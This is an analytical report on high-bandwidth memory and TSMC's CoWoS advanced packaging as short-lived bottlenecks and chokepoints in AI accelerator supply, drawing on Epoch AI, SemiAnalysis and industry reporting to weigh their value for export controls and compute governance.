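# Advanced Packaging and High-Bandwidth Memory as Short-Lived Chokepoints in AI Chip Supply

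## How an AI chip is put together and who makes its parts

An AI accelerator is a packaged chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Each accelerator is an assembly of dies, which are pieces of silicon cut from wafers. Making one takes three inputs that only a handful of companies can supply: advanced logic dies, which do the computing; high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which holds the data and delivers it quickly; and advanced packaging, which joins the two so closely that they work as a single device. Supply of all three has been tight since 2023, according to the research group Epoch AI's *FAQ* on its chip-component data.

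Governments can count, license or withhold AI chips by controlling a part that AI developers need and few firms make. The United States has restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China since December 2024, and some proposals for international agreements on AI would also use memory or packaging as a control point. But manufacturers can expand production, and a rule written around a scarce part may outlast the scarcity. How soon that happens depends first on what these parts are and who makes them.

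### From wafer to package

Nvidia says its Rubin GPU has two compute dies, each about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure, with 336 billion transistors in total. The compute dies sit beside up to 288 gigabytes of HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, in stacks twelve dies high.

Logic dies for chips like this begin in a fab run by TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer that does about 90% of the world's advanced-node fabrication by Epoch AI's estimate. The fab works on silicon wafers, usually 300 millimetres across. According to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the policy institute IAPS, machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light through a patterned mask, etch away the material that the pattern leaves exposed, and repeat the process for the next layer. After hundreds of steps, the transistors and their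 wiring are complete. The wafer then goes to another plant, which cuts it into dies and tests them.

HBM starts as wafers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, which the maker then processes further. ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) records the steps that SK Hynix, the largest producer, described at an engineering conference in August 2026. The company etches deep holes into the silicon and fills them with copper. These vertical connections, called through-silicon vias, carry signals and power between dies, and an HBM4 part has more than 20,000 of them. SK Hynix then adds metal wiring, grinds the wafer thin, finishes its back and cuts it into dies. It stacks these on a base die that handles communication with the processor. A finished HBM4 stack of twelve or sixteen memory dies is 775 micrometres tall, about the thickness of one untreated wafer.

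Taller stacks are more likely to fail because every bond has to work. If each bond succeeds with probability *p*, a stack with *n* bonds works with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per bond, eight memory dies on a base die give a yield of 92%, twelve give 89% and sixteen give 85%. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025) use this model in *Scaling the Memory Wall* but warn that it overstates the yield of tall stacks, because a slight unevenness that is harmless over a few layers can ruin a stack of many. HBM also takes more silicon than ordinary memory. Micron, the American memory maker, told the same conference that a given capacity of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, takes about three times as much silicon as DDR5, the current standard for ordinary memory. ServeTheHome's *Micron Evolving Memory Architectures for AI at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that in a GPU package with eight twelve-high stacks, or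 96 memory dies, the memory silicon can cover more than eight times the area of the GPU die.

TSMC joins logic and memory in a process it calls CoWoS, or Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate, a name that follows the order of the steps. TSMC uses microscopic solder bumps to bond the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side onto an interposer, a thin wiring layer that is still in wafer form. According to WikiChip's *Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate (CoWoS)*, it then grinds the interposer from below to expose the vertical connections inside, adds larger solder bumps there and cuts the wafer into separate units. Each unit then goes onto a substrate, the base through which the chip draws power and exchanges signals with the rest of the server.

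The original version, CoWoS-S, uses a silicon interposer of up to about 2,700 square millimetres, or 3.3 times the largest area that one lithographic exposure can print. For bigger assemblies, TSMC's *CoWoS®* page recommends CoWoS-R, whose interposer is polymer and copper, or CoWoS-L, which embeds small silicon bridges where the wiring has to be densest. CoWoS has been in volume production since 2012, so TSMC already knew the process when AI demand arrived a decade later, but it had too few production lines to meet that demand.

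Packaging failures are expensive because the logic die and the memory already attached to it are scrapped, so SK Hynix tests every memory stack before shipping it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that 95–99% of CoWoS-S packages survive, and somewhat fewer of the more complicated CoWoS-L packages.

### Why ordinary memory and ordinary packaging are too slow

A logic die can compute only on data that has reached it. When a language model writes, the GPU produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, it reads from memory the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training, and a growing record of the conversation so far. NVIDIA calls this phase "fundamentally memory subsystem bound". NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells memory improvements, but arithmetic supports it. Its Rubin GPU has a peak memory bandwidth of 22 terabytes per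 second, so reading the full 288 gigabytes of memory once takes about 13 milliseconds. A model that fills the memory and uses all its weights for every token can therefore make at most about 76 passes a second, however fast the logic is. One pass can serve many users at once, but this doesn't increase the maximum number of passes per second.

An ordinary DDR5 memory module moves 50 to 100 gigabytes per second, according to Naji's *Total Recall*, an analysis for the investment bank William Blair. At 100 gigabytes per second, the same pass would take nearly three seconds, and matching Rubin's bandwidth would take 220 modules.

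HBM is fast mostly because it has many data wires. Bandwidth is the number of data wires multiplied by the rate of each wire, and an HBM4 stack has 2,048 data connections where a DDR5 module has 64. At 8 gigabits per second each, 2,048 connections carry about two terabytes per second. Even an HBM3E stack, with half as many connections, needs over a thousand wires to the neighbouring processor, and Patel and colleagues point out that neither a circuit board nor an ordinary package substrate can route wires so densely. An interposer can route them because its wiring is much finer. The copper lines in a CoWoS-L silicon bridge, for example, are less than a micrometre wide.

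The wires also have to be short, because longer wires are slower and use more energy, so the memory must sit right against the edge of the logic die. Connections to other chips take up two of the die's four edges. That leaves two for memory, so adding capacity means stacking the memory upwards. Conventional packaging only protected a die from damage and gave it connectors. Firms that package and test chips for others (OSATs, such as ASE and Amkor) have long offered it as a service.

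Demands on memory are also rising. By Micron's figures, the computing speed of accelerators roughly triples every two years while HBM bandwidth less than doubles, so the ratio of speed to bandwidth grows by more than half over the same period. Designers respond by putting more memory on each chip. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 on the older H200, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). A forecast of memory demand based only on the number of chips will therefore be too low.

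### How long a chip spends in production

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the logic dies roughly 16 weeks before the finished accelerator ships and packages them roughly 8 weeks before. The chip designer must have the HBM when packaging begins, so the memory must also arrive at least 8 weeks before shipment. The estimate for logic dies is less certain, since Epoch's later data set uses 10 weeks, with a range of 8 to 14, and its FAQ gives 12. The 10-week figure counts from the day the fab finishes the wafer. This is consistent with the remaining steps, which are one to four weeks of testing and cutting, then about eight weeks of packaging, assembly and final tests.

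Because of the order of assembly, a regulator would not see a halt to HBM deliveries affect shipments for about two months, or longer where firms hold stocks. Nvidia's balance sheet for January 2026 listed $8.8 billion of unfinished goods, and Epoch AI assumes that about 70% of the unfinished GPUs had already entered packaging, with their memory committed. A packaging shortage would leave finished logic dies waiting to be packaged.

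These times are how long production takes on existing lines. Adding a new line takes much longer, and that lead time determines how long a shortage lasts.

### How few suppliers there are

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares the concentration of each step on a scale that antitrust agencies use for mergers, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). The calculation squares each firm's market share *s*, adds the squares and multiplies by 10,000:

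HHI = 10,000 × Σ *s*²

A monopoly scores 10,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and US agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce that score, which is easier to picture than the score itself.

| Step | Leading supplier | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
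| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | TSMC, about 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 | 1 |

The packaging score of 8,100 is the square of TSMC's 90% market share, a figure Akimitsu takes from the market-research firm TrendForce. Akimitsu leaves the other 10% out of the sum, as if it belonged to many tiny firms, so 8,100 is the lowest score possible with a 90% share. The score also depends on defining the market narrowly, around CoWoS. The conclusion would hold even if the share were well below 90%, since a share of 80% would still give a score of at least 6,400.

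The memory score matches the market shares for the last quarter of 2025 in Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*, which were 57% for SK Hynix, 22% for Samsung and 21% for Micron. By the second quarter of 2026 the shares had changed to 50%, 33% and 18%, which gives a score of about 3,900, down from roughly 4,760 a year earlier. Although memory became less concentrated over that year, Epoch AI still described all three suppliers as effectively sold out in May 2026.

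Concentration also depends on whether one counts firms or governments. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) attributes 97% of HBM wafer production to the three companies. SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean, and Micron is American. Combining the two South Korean shares brings the index for the second quarter of 2026 to about 7,200, not far below packaging's. A diplomat who wants to restrict HBM therefore has to persuade two governments, although three companies compete in the market.

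No version of the index measures how quickly a newcomer could enter. SK Hynix began developing HBM in 2009, when most of the industry was holding back, and reached high-volume production six years later, in 2015. A follower might need less time because it has a working product to study.

### Bottleneck, chokepoint and anchor

Policy needs to distinguish bottlenecks from chokepoints, though discussions of AI chips often use the words as synonyms. A bottleneck is the input that limits total output at a given time. TSMC's CoWoS packaging was a bottleneck around the start of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used 98% of the supply in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then added capacity, the four companies' share fell to between 83% and 86% for the rest of 2025, and memory became the tighter constraint.

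A chokepoint is an input controlled by so few suppliers that someone can deny access to it or watch who gets it. Akimitsu draws here on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who distinguish the power to cut rivals off from the power to gather information on what passes through. ASML's monopoly on EUV machines is the clearest example. CoWoS packaging is another, and it remained one when supply eased in 2025 because customers still had to get nearly all of it from TSMC.

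An anchor is the physical quantity or supplier that a rule depends on to stay meaningful. HBM is the anchor of the December 2024 U.S. control. According to AI Frontiers, officials could restrict HBM by itself because manufacturers make it separately from the GPU and join the two only in packaging.

People who argue for governing AI through its hardware have tended to conflate these properties. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists a concentrated supply chain among the features that make computing power governable, with TSMC and ASML as leading examples. It also describes the chain as slow to expand, and acknowledges that these facts could change. They need not change together, because TSMC can double its packaging output and still be almost the only supplier.

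A treaty might assume that no party can double its accelerator output within a year because the packaging lines are full. That treaty relies on a bottleneck, and its assumption no longer holds once TSMC or anyone else builds enough lines. An export licence for TSMC's packaging services relies on a chokepoint. It can remain effective however much TSMC expands, but it fails when a supplier not covered by the licence can do the same work at scale. Anyone drafting either rule has to ask whether it can rely on packaging or memory at all, and if so, for how many years.

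## Working out which part limits AI chip output

A surplus of one of an accelerator's three inputs can't make up for a shortage of another. Suppose AI chip designers can get *L* logic wafers, *P* packaging wafers and *H* gigabytes of HBM in a quarter, and each chip uses *l*, *p* and *h* of them. Then

output = min(*L*/*l*, *P*/*p*, *H*/*h*)

The part with the smallest quotient is the bottleneck. Outsiders can't fill in this formula directly, because suppliers don't publish what each customer receives. The value of *L* also depends on how much AI designers will pay to take wafers away from phone makers. Epoch AI therefore estimates how many AI chips the main designers sold, calculates how much of each part went into them, and divides that by the part's world supply. If AI chips use nearly all of the supply of a part, that part probably limits output.

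### Counting back from finished chips

Epoch AI covers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon for each quarter of 2024 and 2025. It estimates unit sales mainly by dividing each company's AI chip revenue by an average price, then adds chips that used up parts but never appeared in sales. In April 2025, for example, new US export rules stopped Nvidia from selling the H20, a chip it made for China, and Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory. Dividing the write-off by the cost of making one H20 gives 600,000 to 700,000 chips.

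The next step converts chips into parts:

- logic wafers = chips ÷ (chips per logic wafer × logic yield × packaging yield)
- packaging wafers = chips ÷ (packages per packaging wafer × packaging yield)
- HBM in dollars = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

Packaging yield appears in all three lines because a failed package wastes all three parts.

Suppose that a logic wafer holds enough dies for 30 accelerators, that 70% of the dies work, that a packaging wafer holds 15 packages, and that 97% of packages survive. A million accelerators then need about 49,000 logic wafers and 69,000 packaging wafers. Epoch AI's estimates imply a world supply in 2025 of about 3.8 million advanced logic wafers but only about 640,000 packaging wafers, so the million accelerators would take about 1.3% of the logic wafers and 11% of the packaging wafers.

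Epoch AI then assigns each part to the quarter in which a factory probably used it. A quarter has 13 weeks, so with the later data set's 10-week lag for logic, it assigns ten-thirteenths of the logic to the quarter before the sale and the rest to the quarter of the sale. For packaging and HBM, whose lag is shorter, it assigns two-thirds to the earlier quarter. Without these shifts, a part would look more plentiful than it was when supply is growing fast, because this quarter's chips would be divided by this quarter's larger capacity.

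World supply is the hardest quantity to estimate, and Epoch AI uses a different method for each part. For logic, it starts with TSMC's published revenue from 3-nanometre wafers, which was $8.01 billion in the last quarter of 2025. (The nanometre figure names a generation of manufacturing process, and smaller numbers mean newer generations.) At $20,000 a wafer, that is about 400,000 wafers. Other firms hold a tenth of advanced capacity, so the world total is about 445,000.

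TSMC publishes nothing comparable for packaging, so Epoch AI interpolates linearly between analysts' year-end estimates of monthly capacity. To estimate the size of the HBM market, it divides one supplier's HBM revenue by that supplier's market share. For example, $4 billion in sales and a 50% share would imply an $8 billion market. It checks the quarterly results against annual market totals from Micron of $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025.

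### How far to trust the estimates

Because almost every input is uncertain, Epoch AI runs a Monte Carlo simulation. It gives each input a low, a central and a high value, then draws a random number for each from a triangular distribution, in which values near the centre are most likely and the probability falls linearly on either side. It calculates the shares from these draws, repeats the process many times, and reports the median and the range containing the middle 90% of results.

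The simulation also helps check the inputs, because designers can't use more of a part than exists. For 2025 as a whole, the four designers' estimated use exceeded supply in almost no draws for packaging and about 5% of draws for HBM. The estimates for single quarters are less reliable. In the first quarter of 2025, estimated packaging use was so close to estimated supply that it exceeded supply in a meaningful share of draws.

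Epoch AI samples each input independently, so an overestimate in one tends to cancel an underestimate in another. But errors can share a cause. If its packaging yield estimates were too high for every chip, for example, those errors would not cancel, and the true uncertainty would be wider than the published range.

Packaging capacity is the weakest input to the estimate. Analysts' figures for the end of 2025 range from 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month, which alone could move an estimated share of 84% to anywhere between 78% and 90%. Epoch AI compares its results with those of other analysts, and they often match closely. For example, it estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 packaging wafers in 2024, while the bank JP Morgan estimates 192,000. The gap is larger for Google's chips. Epoch AI estimates that they used 81,000 wafers in 2025, while JP Morgan estimates 96,000 for Broadcom, which produces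 them with Google. But these comparisons mostly test the estimate of use, not the estimate of capacity. Epoch AI does compare some shares, but one of its reference points is the trade site SemiWiki, which also supplied some of its capacity figures, so agreement with SemiWiki is weaker evidence than agreement with an independent source.

Epoch AI's estimates for logic are better supported. Its figures for TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in each quarter of 2025 are 4% to 13% higher than those from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which made its own count. Epoch AI suggests that its use of a single fixed price per wafer may explain the difference.

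Counting HBM in dollars can also mislead because the market's dollar value can grow when prices rise, even if suppliers ship no more gigabytes. Newer generations cost more per gigabyte, so dollar figures overstate the share of memory going to designers that buy the newest HBM and understate the share going to buyers of older HBM, as Chinese firms mostly were in 2024. Dollar shares are good enough for spotting a shortage, but a rule that limits gigabytes or stacks would require counting those units directly.

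Epoch AI labels the supply that the four designers did not use "Other". This remainder combines purchases by other designers, idle capacity, stocks and error, so a large remainder does not necessarily mean there was slack. In the last quarter of 2024, when Chinese companies were stockpiling ahead of the US controls, it came to 36% of the HBM market, or about $2.65 billion. It fell to 15% the next quarter.

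### What the shares for 2025 mean

In its first published result, Epoch AI found that the four designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025 but only about 12% of the world's advanced logic. Epoch AI concluded that packaging and memory were the main limits on AI chip production that year.

Epoch AI's later statement that the four took roughly 80–85% of CoWoS seems to conflict with this because the figures cover different periods. The first version gives one share for all 2025 chips. Because of the lag, its packaging window opened in about November 2024, when the lines were full, and closed before the end of 2025, by which time TSMC had more lines. The later version gives quarterly shares, and "80–85%" loosely describes the last three quarters of 2025, after the share had fallen from its peak. For the full calendar year, it gives 87% of packaging, 90% of HBM and 10%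 of advanced logic. The two versions also treat unfinished stock differently, so they would not match exactly even over the same months.

AI chips used a low share of TSMC's advanced logic wafers, but its fabs were still busy, largely with chips for phones and computers. Epoch AI thinks Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometre wafers than all four AI designers combined. An AI designer that wanted more wafers could take them from another customer by offering TSMC a higher price, but it could not do the same for packaging, because almost all the other packaging customers were also making AI chips.

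If AI chips use a share *s* of the supply of a part, AI chip output can grow by at most a factor of 1/*s* before someone has to build new capacity, even if AI chip designers outbid every other buyer.

| Part and year | AI share | Most that AI output could grow without new capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic, 2025 | 10% | 900% |
| CoWoS packaging, 2025 | 87% | 15% |
| HBM, 2025 | 90% | 11% |
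| TSMC 3 nm wafers, 2026 | just under 60% | about 70% |
| TSMC 3 nm wafers, 2027 (forecast) | 86% | 16% |

The figures in the last column are upper limits, because Apple would not give up all its wafers at any likely price, and a phone maker with a signed contract can't lose its wafers immediately. Still, the difference between 900% and 15% is so large that it would remain even if the inputs were off by a lot.

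The 3-nanometre figures come from *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, an analysis by Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) for SemiAnalysis. Comparing them with Epoch AI's 10% would exaggerate how quickly AI's share rose. Epoch AI counts only accelerators, as a share of all wafers from 5 nanometres down to 3. SemiAnalysis also counts the central processors and networking chips in AI servers, and measures the total as a share of 3-nanometre wafers alone.

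### Packaging, then memory, then wafers

Epoch AI's data begin in 2024, so the evidence for 2023 is mostly what TSMC said at the time. In September 2023 its chairman, Mark Liu, told an interviewer that the problem was a shortage of CoWoS capacity, "not the shortage of AI chips" (Shilov, *TSMC*, 2023). Demand for CoWoS had suddenly tripled, according to TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Shortage, TSMC Expects Capacity Will Catch Up in 1.5 Years* (2023). Liu expected the shortage to last about eighteen months, until around March 2025.

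By Epoch AI's numbers, he was almost exactly right. The four designers' share of CoWoS was still near 100% in the first quarter of 2025 and fell to 83% in the second. But the shortage eased unevenly. In mid-2025 the industry was reportedly building up stocks of chips packaged with CoWoS-S, the older version, while CoWoS-L remained in short supply because Nvidia's new Blackwell chips needed it. An average over all CoWoS lines therefore hides the continuing shortage for designers of Blackwell-type chips.

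The shortage did not end for TSMC either. In October 2025, seven months after Liu's date, the company told investors that AI capacity was tight in both wafers and packaging and that it would still be working to narrow the CoWoS gap in 2026, according to StatementDog's transcript of the call, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. TSMC had added the new lines roughly when Liu forecast, but the shortage continued because customers by then wanted far more than they had in 2023. A rule that has to expire when a shortage ends would require forecasts of both supply and demand, and demand is harder to predict.

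As packaging eased in 2025, HBM became the tighter limit. The four designers' share of the HBM market rose from 64% at the end of 2024 to about 85% in the next quarter and 97% by the end of 2025. Part of the jump came from the US controls, which removed Chinese buyers. Most of the rest came from Nvidia, whose newer chips carry much more memory. Nvidia's share of the market rose from 46% in 2024 to 69% in 2025, while the market roughly doubled. According to Epoch AI, large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and for the lithography machines to go in them. They would be unlikely to do so if another part limited them more. Epoch AI expects the memory bottleneck to last through 2027.

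In 2026 TSMC's 3-nanometre process (N3) also became a limit. Until then its main users had been phones and personal computers. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 are all moving to it at about the same time, along with the processors and network chips around them. Chiam and colleagues argue that this caught TSMC unprepared, because its yearly investment did not pass its previous peak until 2025, although the AI boom began in late 2022. They expected AI to take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026, with phones and computers taking nearly all the rest, and they modelled AI's share at 86% in 2027. Some of that increase will come from phone makers moving to the newer 2-nanometre process as they had already planned, rather than from AI designers outbidding them.

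N3 output can't grow quickly because TSMC has run out of cleanroom, the dust-free factory space where the machines stand. Chiam and colleagues expect N3 lines to run at more than 100% of their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026, and they think TSMC won't be able to meet demand in full for two years. In the meantime, TSMC is converting 5-nanometre machines to 3-nanometre work and adding fabs. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese account of TSMC's October 2026 call with investors, gives starting dates of early 2027 for a 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, Taiwan, the third quarter of 2027 for one in Arizona, and 2028 for one in Japan. On the same call, TSMC announced another fab in Tainan, also for 2028.

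For now, more N3 wafers for AI chips could come from those planned for smartphones. Chiam and colleagues estimated that moving 5% of the 2026 smartphone wafers to AI would yield about 100,000 more Rubin GPUs, and moving 25% about 700,000. They expected some of this to happen without a bidding war, because expensive memory was raising the price of phones and reducing sales. But the extra logic dies would be useless without HBM, and the memory makers had little to spare. In the formula, *L*/*l* and *H*/*h* were close in 2026, so raising either one would soon have left the other as the limit.

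### Was packaging still short in 2026?

The evidence on packaging in 2026 conflicts. In March, Chiam and colleagues described CoWoS as "tight but easing" and identified wafers as the dominant bottleneck. They noted that TSMC's customers had other packaging options. ASE and Amkor had already taken on CoWoS work, and Google and Amazon were starting to use EMIB, a competing technology from Intel.

In June, TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) reported a prediction that the gap between CoWoS supply and demand would halve by the end of the year. A Taiwanese newspaper had attributed the prediction to unnamed institutional investors. TrendForce's own researchers were more cautious and expected the severe shortage to begin to moderate by 2027.

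A month later TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, sounded less relaxed. According to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he said packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". The headline of Wang (2026), *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*, uses a quotation that is not in the transcript. Wei's actual wording is arguably stronger, since it makes packaging a bottleneck. In mid-September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) still listed packaging as in short supply, alongside TSMC's two newest wafer processes.

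These accounts are largely compatible, because a shortage can be "easing" while supply is still "tight". If the gap shrinks from 20% to 10%, customers still can't get all the packages they would have bought. The accounts do disagree about whether packaging or wafers limited output first. If Wei was right, finished logic dies should have been waiting for a place on a packaging line. Consistent with this, he said he welcomed Intel's EMIB because it would help TSMC's customers get their wafers into packages. Yet when an analyst asked on the same call whether demand for 3-nanometre and newer wafers exceeded supply by more than 30% to 50%, Wei gave no number but called the gap "very big". TSMC's inventory rose by seven days' worth that quarter, but this doesn't settle the question because the company attributed most of the increase to the start of 2-nanometre production.

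The investors' percentages can't settle it either. The same TrendForce report puts TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2026 at 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month, while the benchmarks Epoch AI uses for the end of the year range from 90,000 to 110,000. Those estimates are too far apart to test a predicted gap of 10%. Most likely, packaging was much less of an obstacle in 2026 than at the start of 2025, relative to the other parts, but had so little spare capacity that it could still hold back particular customers. A rule written in mid-2025 on the assumption that the packaging shortage was over would have come too early.

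### Why shortages are easy to misread

The 2026 evidence is hard to interpret partly because TSMC plans its packaging lines around its wafer supply. As Chiam and colleagues point out, TSMC gains nothing by building CoWoS lines that it has no wafers to fill. Suppose it has wafers for 100 chips and builds packaging for 105. The packaging lines run at 95% and look almost as scarce as the wafers, even though another packaging line would add nothing to output. If TSMC then finds another 10% of wafers, packaging becomes the bottleneck. When nearly 100% of a part's supply is in use, that part may therefore be limiting output, but only a test of what happens when supply changes could prove it.

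A regulator can limit chip output by restricting a part that is not the scarcest, provided that the part's suppliers have little spare capacity. In the example, a rule that removed 10% of packaging capacity would cut output from 100 chips to between 94 and 95, even though packaging was not the bottleneck when the rule began.

Orders are a worse guide than use because customers who fear a shortage ask for more than they need, hoping to receive enough after TSMC cuts everyone back. Wei told analysts in July 2026 that he believed what each customer told him about its needs, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". If capacity is 100 and real demand is 110, the gap is 10% of capacity, but if every buyer adds a tenth to its order, the gap appears to be 21%. The gap in the TrendForce report could likewise halve without any new production lines if buyers stopped padding their orders. TSMC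 tries to correct for padding by checking on the data centres where its chips are due to go, down to the racks. By October it was sending staff to inspect building sites and power supplies in the United States, according to 张.

Epoch AI's method starts from chips that companies actually made, so it avoids padded orders, but it doesn't measure whether anyone needed those chips. Some of the packaging used at the peak, around the end of 2024, went into H20s that Nvidia later wrote off. Nvidia also held about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, probably to sell in China once it had permission. Those chips used packaging and memory just as chips in working data centres do, so a production line can be full partly because a company is betting on future export rules.

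The method also compares only logic, packaging and HBM, so it can miss a shortage of another part that holds up production while those three appear to be in adequate supply. Wei mentioned in July that chip testers were in short supply because some customers' products now need more testing. Power-management chips, which data centres use in large numbers and TSMC makes on decades-old processes, were also in short supply.

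Finally, most news of shortages comes from people who gain from them. A supplier that says it is sold out can raise its prices, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* describes such a plan. After TSMC's October 2026 call, people in its supply chain told Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, that they heard the company asserting its bargaining power more openly. TSMC's rivals gain too. *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) reports that tight capacity at TSMC was sending work to other foundries and packaging firms by July, and those firms have an incentive to tell investors that the overflow will continue.

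The shortages may still be real. When Wei complained about packaging, he also welcomed a competitor, which would be odd if he only wanted to raise the price of CoWoS. But TSMC earns more from wafers than from packaging, so it would profit from anyone who helped it sell more wafers. Spending is better evidence than public statements. In January 2026, TSMC planned to invest $52–56 billion that year, and by July it had raised the figure to $60–64 billion. Wei said the increase was mostly because of demand and partly because machines had become more expensive. The total doesn't show which part TSMC thinks is scarcest. TSMC reports packaging together with testing, mask-making and other items, at 10% to 20% of the budget. When an analyst asked for the packaging figure alone, Wei declined to give it and said TSMC moves money between wafers and packaging depending on where the bottleneck is.

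## Measuring how fast advanced packaging capacity grows

TSMC tells investors how fast its CoWoS capacity is growing, but not how large it is. TrendForce's *TSMC Plans Rapid CoWoS Expansion Through 2026 in Response to Client Demand* (2024) reports that Jun He, the TSMC vice president in charge of packaging, joked at an industry event in September 2024 that he had left the numbers out of his slides because customers complained so often about the shortage. In October 2025 the company declined to give analysts a capacity figure for the coming year, according to VectorShift's summary of the call. The available figures come from analysts and trade reporters, who often get them from the firms that sell TSMC its packaging machines.

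### TSMC's capacity from 2023 to 2028

| End of year | Wafers per month | Growth factor over the year | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | | outside estimate |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6 (2.2–3.1) | outside estimate |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9 (1.6–2.1) | outside estimate |
| 2026 | 120,000–140,000 | 1.9 (1.6–2.2) | forecast |
| 2027 | at least 200,000 | 1.5 (1.4–1.7) | reported target |
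| 2028 | 260,000 | 1.3 | reported plan |

Each growth factor is the midpoint of one range divided by the midpoint of the range before it. The brackets show the lowest and highest values the factor could take if the true values lay at opposite ends of the two ranges.

From the end of 2023 to the end of 2026, capacity grows about ninefold, or by a factor of 2.1 a year, doubling in a little over eleven months. The plan for 2028 implies a factor of 1.4 a year after 2026, which means doubling in two years. The growth rate falls mainly because the base is larger. TSMC added about 33,000 wafers of monthly capacity in 2025 and was due to add 60,000 in 2026, 70,000 in 2027 and 60,000 in 2028.

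Most of the later figures come from equipment makers. Eastmoney's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026) relays a Taiwanese trade report from July on what TSMC had told them. By their account, capacity was a little over 30,000 wafers a month in 2024 and 70,000 in 2025. TSMC had planned 110,000 for the end of 2026 but was going to exceed 130,000. The equipment makers took its 2027 target of about 200,000 as a minimum, and optimists hoped for 240,000 to 260,000 by the end of that year. TSMC's reported plan for 2028, which comes from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), an AI-drafted digest of another Taiwanese report, is roughly what the optimists expected a year sooner. TrendForce gives the 2027 target some support, citing a TSMC plan to expand CoWoS by more than 60% by 2027, which would raise capacity from 130,000 wafers a month to about 208,000.

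TSMC's published growth rates provide a check on outsiders' capacity estimates. In May 2026 the company forecast growth of more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027. Five years at 80% multiply capacity by 1.8⁵, or about 19, so 200,000 wafers in 2027 would imply at most about 10,600 in 2022. A year earlier TSMC had given 80% a year for 2022 to 2026, according to the Taipei Times (2025). That multiplies capacity by 10.5 over four years, so 130,000 wafers in 2026 would imply about 12,400 in 2022. Both results are just below the estimates for 2023, as they should be. The estimates also fit He's statement in August 2026 that TSMC had nearly doubled CoWoS capacity in each of the past three years, as reported in TrendForce's *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026). The 2023 estimate is the least reliable, and the growth factor of 2.6 depends on it.

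A small change in an annual growth rate can compound into a large change in capacity. When TSMC raised its annual growth figure for 2022 to 2026 from 60% to 80%, the implied capacity at the end of 2026 rose by 60%.

Year-end figures also overstate how much TSMC can package during the year. If capacity rises steadily from 70,000 to 130,000 wafers a month over 2026, TSMC can package about 1.2 million wafers that year, whereas multiplying the December rate by twelve would give 1.56 million. The first number is the right one to compare with a year's output of chips.

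### Why TSMC can add packaging lines quickly

The wiring in an interposer is far coarser than the smallest features of a logic die, so packaging lines don't need EUV machines or have to wait for ASML to deliver them. They also use different suppliers. Wafer fabs depend largely on a few international equipment makers, but TSMC developed CoWoS itself, and Taiwanese firms can build many of the machines it requires, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Speeds Advanced Packaging Ramp to Three Quarters, Stresses Local Equipment* (2025). TSMC reportedly called local suppliers crucial to shortening the ramp.

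Packaging machines take at least seven to nine months to arrive after TSMC orders them, according to Chen (2026), *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*. Tom's Hardware reported in October 2026 that lead times had stretched to eight months, but eight months is within the range equipment makers gave in July, so the report is weak evidence that waits were getting longer.

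TSMC has also shortened the other stages. In 2024 He said the company had cut the time to build an advanced packaging plant from between three and five years to less than two, and sometimes to a year and a half. In September 2025 he said that TSMC now had to complete some expansions within a year, or even bring lines to peak capacity within three quarters. AI chip designers had cut the time between finishing a design and mass-producing it from seven quarters to three. The machines alone can take nine months to arrive, so TSMC orders them while the product is still in development and adjusts them later, which means it sometimes has to guess what it will need.

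These statements come from a supplier speaking to impatient customers, so He had reason to make TSMC sound fast. But the capacity figures make them believable, because TSMC is unlikely to have nearly doubled its capacity every year if each new plant still took three to five years to build.

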